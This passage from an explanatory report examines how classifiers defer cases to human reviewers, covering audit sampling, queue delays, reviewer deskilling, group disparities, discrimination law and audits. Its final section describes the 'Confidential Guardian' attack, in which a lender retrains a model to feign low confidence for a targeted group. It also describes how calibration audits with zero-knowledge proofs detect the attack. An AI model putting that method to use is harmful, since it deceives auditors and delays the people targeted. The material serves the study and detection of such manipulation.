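| Higher | 60,000 | 400 | 2.7 | 150 | 400 |

Without the weights, the audit would give an estimated error rate of 3.3%. The weights make the estimate correct on average, with a margin of about 760 errors, compared with about 870 for an ordinary random audit. A random audit would need about 1,170 reports instead of 900 to match that margin.

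The weighted audit estimates the total better but finds fewer of the confident mistakes. It includes fewer than three scooter errors on average instead of four, and the chance of missing them all rises from 2% to 7%.

Zrnic and Candès's full method also uses the model's predictions as a starting point. For each report $i$, let $g_i$ be the chance of error implied by the classifier's confidence, $\pi_i$ the chance of selection, and $e_i$ equal to 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then

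$$\text{estimated errors}=\sum_{\text{all } i} g_i+\sum_{\text{audited } i}\frac{e_i-g_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If a classifier's overconfident scores imply 450 errors when there are 2,000, the second sum adds 1,550 on average, so the estimate is still unbiased. Bad confidence scores do widen its margin of error.

This works only if every report has some chance of selection. If the office spent the whole audit on the 30,000 less certain reports, it could not estimate the errors among the other 60,000. A tiny chance of selection is hardly better. Suppose the audit includes just six of the 60,000, so each has a weight of 10,000. In 96% of such audits, the six contain no error and the estimate for that group is zero. In the other 4%, the estimate is usually 10,000. These estimates average 400, the correct number, but no single audit gives an estimate close to it.

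To avoid this, Zrnic and Candès mix the uncertainty-based rule with a uniform one:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x)=(1-\tau)\,\pi(x)+\tau\,\frac{n_b}{n},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of labels the budget allows and $n$ is the number of cases. They tune $\tau$ on past data if they have any, and use one half by default when labels arrive one at a time. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, the method could save over 80% of the labels that a classical random sample needs. That classical sample makes no use of a model, and the quantities were things like approval ratings. An error audit has less to gain, because a confidence score is a poor guide to which confident answers are wrong.

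A badly chosen mix can be worse than no targeting. If the office audited 800 of the less certain reports and 100 of the others, but errors were equally common in both groups, the margin would be about 1,760 errors, twice that of a random audit. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports this kind of failure in survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. The researchers had trained the model on a small data set, so its uncertainty estimates were poor, and sampling by uncertainty gave less accurate results than uniform sampling.

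They estimate how large the model's errors are across the data and choose the mix with the smallest expected variance, while allowing for error in those estimates. They prove that, with enough data and a consistent estimate of the best mix, the result is no worse than either uniform sampling or the original rule. In the survey, the mix beat both. But the error estimates have to come from labelled cases, so an office that has only labelled deferred cases should start with a uniform audit.

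### Dividing 10,000 reviews

Auditing a report takes time that a reviewer could have spent on an uncertain one. How many errors that time would have prevented depends on the reports near the cutoff. Suppose the classifier's error rate falls steadily across the 10,000 least certain reports, from 45% for the least certain to 15% at the cutoff, and reviewers get 10% of them wrong. A review at the cutoff then prevents 0.05 errors on average, compared with 0.2 across all 10,000. The table shows what happens if the office moves reviews from the reports nearest the cutoff to a random audit and corrects the errors the audit finds. It assumes that second readers settle the disagreements correctly and doesn't count their time.

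| Random audit | Uncertain reports reviewed | Extra wrong answers | Margin on the error rate | Chance of including any of nine grave misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | No estimate | 0% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 3 | ±2.9 points | 1% |
| 900 | 9,100 | 36 | ±1.0 point | 9% |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 152 | ±0.6 points | 22% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 460 | ±0.5 points | 39% |

An audit of 900 cases adds 36 wrong answers to the 3,000 the office already has. That is a small increase in exchange for learning the error rate among nine tenths of its output, and correcting the scooter code alone would fix 400 errors a year. Expanding the audit from 900 to 5,000 cases would add more than 400 further errors and only halve the margin of error. Spending about a tenth of the review budget on the audit therefore looks reasonable here, though the same audit would add more errors in an office whose reviewers are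 much better than the classifier near the cutoff.

The audit also makes the training data more representative. Each of the 900 audited reports stands for about 100 unreviewed ones, so when the office retrains the classifier, it can give each audited report a weight of 100 and each deferred report a weight of 1. The scooter reports then count roughly in proportion to how common they are.

To find grave misses, it makes more sense to choose reports for audit by potential harm than by confidence. Suppose all nine grave misses are among 3,000 reports that mention chemicals. If the office audits 450 of those and 450 of the rest, the chance of including at least one rises from 9% to 77%, but the margin of error on the overall error rate grows to about 1.4 points. The office could also use a novelty score to select another group for extra attention, as long as the remaining reports keep some chance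 of selection.

The best split also changes over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies decisions, such as whether to accept an applicant, where outcomes are seen only for accepted cases. In the simplest version, the best policy accepts more people at first, because each outcome improves later decisions, and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. By the same logic, an office should audit most heavily when a classifier is new, and again after a change such as a revised code list.

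Auditing takes up a larger share of a small office's reviews, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of reports audited and hardly at all on the number received. An office that receives 10,000 reports a year and can review 1,000 would need to use more than 800 of those reviews for auditing to get a margin of one percentage point. It could audit 300 a year and pool three years of results, but a blind spot that appeared in the first year might go unnoticed until the third.

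## Queues, lost skill and unequal deferral

Deferred cases and random audits take up the same reviewers' time. An annual review budget doesn't show how long each case will wait. An office can employ enough reviewers for the year's cases and still keep people waiting for hours, because cases don't arrive evenly.

### Waiting near capacity

Suppose one reviewer clears 60 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queue model, the average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself, is

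$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\text{ hours},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |

Increasing arrivals by 9%, from 54 to 59 an hour, makes the average case take six times as long. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. If cases arrived exactly a minute apart and each took exactly a minute, no case would wait. With random arrivals, the reviewer sometimes has nothing to do and can't save those minutes for the next rush.

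The one-hour figure is a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty would take weeks of work to reach it. Backlogs also clear slowly. If 90 cases an hour arrive throughout an eight-hour day, a reviewer who handles 60 an hour finishes 240 cases behind. When arrivals return to 54 an hour, the reviewer can clear only six extra cases an hour, so the backlog takes a full working week to clear.

Deferrals are likely to surge when the data change, because the classifier makes more low-confidence predictions. In 2020, the share of injury codes that people assigned at the Bureau of Labor Statistics rose from 6% to 27%. The same proportional increase in deferrals would send a reviewer who had been busy 90% of the time about four times as many cases as they could clear. The office could instead defer a fixed number of cases, which would limit the queue but leave the classifier to decide many low-confidence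 cases.

Two reviewers finish cases sooner if they share a queue than if each has their own. When 108 cases arrive an hour, the average case takes about five minutes, including the wait, with a shared queue and about ten with separate queues.

The office can also include delay in its deferral rule. In the single-reviewer model, one more deferred case adds $\mu/(\mu-\lambda)^2$ hours to the total time that all cases spend in the system. That is 1 hour 40 minutes when 54 cases arrive per hour, and 60 hours when 59 do. In the earlier example, with a £100 error, a £5 review and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the office deferred cases below a confidence of 0.85. If each hour of delay costs £1, the threshold falls to 0.83 at 54 arrivals per hour and 0.25 at 59. Confidence on a yes/no question is never below 0.5, so at 59 arrivals per hour the classifier should decide every new case until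 the queue shortens.

### Deferral under workload limits

A system can also treat each reviewer's capacity as fixed and assign cases to fit it. Alves, Leitão and colleagues tested this on fraud detection in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their method takes a batch of cases, such as one day's, and a limit on how many each analyst can review. It estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right on each case, giving more weight to costly errors. A solver then looks for the best assignment of the whole batch within the limits.

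Suppose two analysts can each check one more application, with these chances of being right:

| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns applications one at a time gives the first to analyst A, who is slightly better at it, and then has to give the second to analyst B. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.55, and swapping the analysts would raise it to 1.80.

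The test used artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and a classifier and nine analysts shared the decisions on them. The method, which planned assignments for the whole batch, reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat a method that assigned cases one at a time, and the sixth was inconclusive. The one-at-a-time method did no better than random assignment in three of the six. But the two methods also differed in how they modelled the analysts' strengths, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from planning the whole batch.

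The analysts were simulated too. Their errors followed a formula based on the features of each application, so they never got tired or changed their habits. The test also required the classifier and each analyst to take about a tenth of the flagged cases, so it compared ways of sharing out the work and did not test how much to defer. The office can change the limits every day without retraining, which helps when staff are away.

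When reviewers reach their limits, the remaining cases go back to the classifier, and after a shift in the data some of these may be unlike anything in its training data. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, extends the method to handle such cases. One version compares each case with the training data, reserves reviewers' time for those that look unfamiliar, and assigns the rest by estimated accuracy. Pearson reports better results than existing methods on artificial bank fraud data, particularly when the data changed. A large enough surge of unfamiliar cases would still exceed reviewers' capacity.

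Alves and colleagues also warn that their method could make the best analyst look worse by assigning them the hardest cases. Suppose one analyst gets 95% of ordinary cases and 75% of hard ones right, and a colleague gets 90% and 60%. If the better analyst gets only hard cases and the colleague only ordinary ones, their recorded accuracy will be 75% and 90% respectively. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

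### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Evidence on whether experts lose skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on screen during the examination. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

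The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have got used to waiting for its signal and searched less carefully without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

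Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, provide the main evidence against lasting harm. In their Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The table shows the share that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
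|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This raised the group's average and made it look as if the group had kept some of its gain. After accounting for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

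For the experienced group, the result is also compatible with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI didn't improve their detection while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but can't rule out a moderate one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six endoscopists.

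The endoscopists still did whole examinations, with an AI prompting them during some, whereas a reviewer of deferred cases may get no prompts but rarely sees an ordinary case. Suppose ten coders used to share 100,000 injury reports a year, each reading 9,000 easy ones and 1,000 hard ones. If the classifier takes the easy reports and all ten coders stay, each gets as much practice on hard reports as before, but if the office keeps only one, that coder gets ten times as much.

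So the skill most at risk is handling ordinary cases, which reviewers need when the classifier fails. The Aberdeen screening service could cope when images failed to reach the AI because its radiologists still read ordinary mammograms. Where people see only deferred cases, experienced reviewers might be out of practice. New staff would have no easy cases to learn from and might not know what a normal one looks like. The colonoscopy studies don't measure these effects. Routine work on random cases, which Alves and colleagues propose for other reasons, would give reviewers some practice. An office could also run the occasional day without the classifier.

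### Higher accuracy and wider gaps

Abstention can work well on average but badly for a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It may then give a confident negative result for a patient who has fluid but no tube, and a confidence threshold won't send that X-ray to a doctor. These patients most need the diagnosis because some of them have not yet been treated.

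Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy if the classifier decides everything | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Cases it decides when it can abstain | 7,000 | 600 | 7,600 |
| Accuracy on those cases | 97% | 55% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 42. Accuracy on group B falls because the classifier assigns high confidence to many of its mistakes in that group.

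Jones and colleagues found in real data that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and can lower accuracy in the worst-performing group. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20. When a model judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

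They explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, its accuracy is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{margin}\ge\tau)}{\Pr(\text{margin}\ge\tau)+\Pr(\text{margin}\le-\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues prove that if a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstention raises the model's accuracy on that group when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below 50%. For example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of $\tau=1$, accuracy rises from 84% to 96% in one group but falls from 40% to 32% in another.

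Models were already known to rely on misleading clues in the five data sets, so the results show that abstention can widen gaps but not how often it does. The accuracy figures also leave out the deferred cases. If reviewers in the invented example get 10% of deferred cases wrong in both groups, final accuracy is about 95% for group A and 69% for group B. The gap is then 26 points, down from the original 30. Deferral has helped both groups, although group B's error rate is still nearly seven times group A's.

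To remedy this, Jones and colleagues train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it classifies least accurately. With this training, abstention improved accuracy in every group. However, the developer has to know which group each training case belongs to, and often doesn't.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Unequal confidence can also be a legal problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares, under UK law, two ways of handling uncertain predictions. In "selective abstention", the system hides the prediction and a person decides without it. In "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with its confidence, as a warning to slow down and think.

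Suppose a lender's model makes low-confidence predictions for 50 of every 1,000 men and 150 of every 1,000 women, because old lending records contain less information about women. If the lender withholds those predictions, women are three times as likely as men to go through a slower manual process.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that might apply. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, and the law allows almost no justification for it. A confidence threshold doesn't mention sex, so a claimant would have to show that low confidence is a close proxy for it, which Sargeant and colleagues think would be difficult. Indirect discrimination is easier to prove because it covers a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, but the lender can defend such a rule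 as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending.

Sargeant and colleagues expect selective abstention to fail the proportionality test, partly because warnings could achieve a similar aim with less harm. They also warn that explicitly treating groups differently may itself be direct discrimination. A lender that tried to close the gap with a separate threshold for each sex would therefore take a legal risk.

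The claim that warnings do less harm is the weak point. Sargeant and colleagues ran no experiment, and they accept that the effect of warnings depends on how people respond. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which a small subset of decision-makers improved on a model by overruling it, while most overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups already better off. The closest test is probably the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which showing or hiding the AI's assessment of doubtful statements made almost no difference to accuracy, but it didn't compare demographic groups.

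A warning also doesn't shorten the queue. Someone still has to read the 150 women's applications, and if the model automatically approves the cases it is confident about, those women wait while other applicants get an immediate answer. Warnings have a clearer advantage where a person decides every case anyway, as in the setting Sargeant and colleagues analyse. A lender that automates the confident cases would help those women more by collecting better data about them than by adding warnings.

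### Feigned uncertainty

An operator could also create uncertainty on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for those people, who then face a long review or extra document requests until many give up. A regulator would see few rejections and an apparently cautious system. The lender is hypothetical, but Rabanser and colleagues built the attack to show that it works.

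They first trained an ordinary model, then retrained it to be unsure about a chosen group while still slightly favouring the correct answer. With $C$ possible answers, the model aims to give the correct one a probability of

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}.$$

For a yes/no question with $\varepsilon=0.2$, this is 60%. The lender can still see which answer the model rates as more likely, but the confidence is low enough to trigger a review.

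In one test, a model predicted whether people would repay loans. The attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. It left accuracy at about 94% in that group and about 92% overall, so an accuracy audit would not have detected it.

An audit of calibration can detect the attack because the model is right more often than its confidence implies. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence on 300 applications. It is really unsure about 200 of them and gets 60% of those right. The other 100 are targets of the attack, and it gets 94% of those right. Its accuracy across all 300 is 71%, which is 11 points above the stated confidence. In the loan test, the gap at the targeted confidence level was also about 11 points.

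The lender might refuse to show its model to an auditor or invent better confidence scores for the audit. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model and runs it on the auditor's reference cases. It then proves that the scores came from that model and that the calibration error at every confidence level is within an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

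The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, so 10,000 cases would take a little over an hour. For a large model that predicted age from photographs, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or more than five weeks for 10,000 cases.

The reference cases have to include enough of the targeted people. If an auditor's sample contains no young applicants for home improvement loans, the auditor will miss the attack. A lender could also make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, for example to 80% when the cutoff is 85%. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, because ordinary models can also be badly calibrated.

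The check also can't detect when a lender neglects a group instead of targeting it. If the lender never collects enough data about some applicants, its model's low confidence in their cases may be justified and pass the calibration test, yet they wait just as long. A regulator could find both problems without access to the model by comparing how often each group's applications go to review, how long they take and how many applicants give up. This comparison wouldn't show whether the lender meant to cause the delay.
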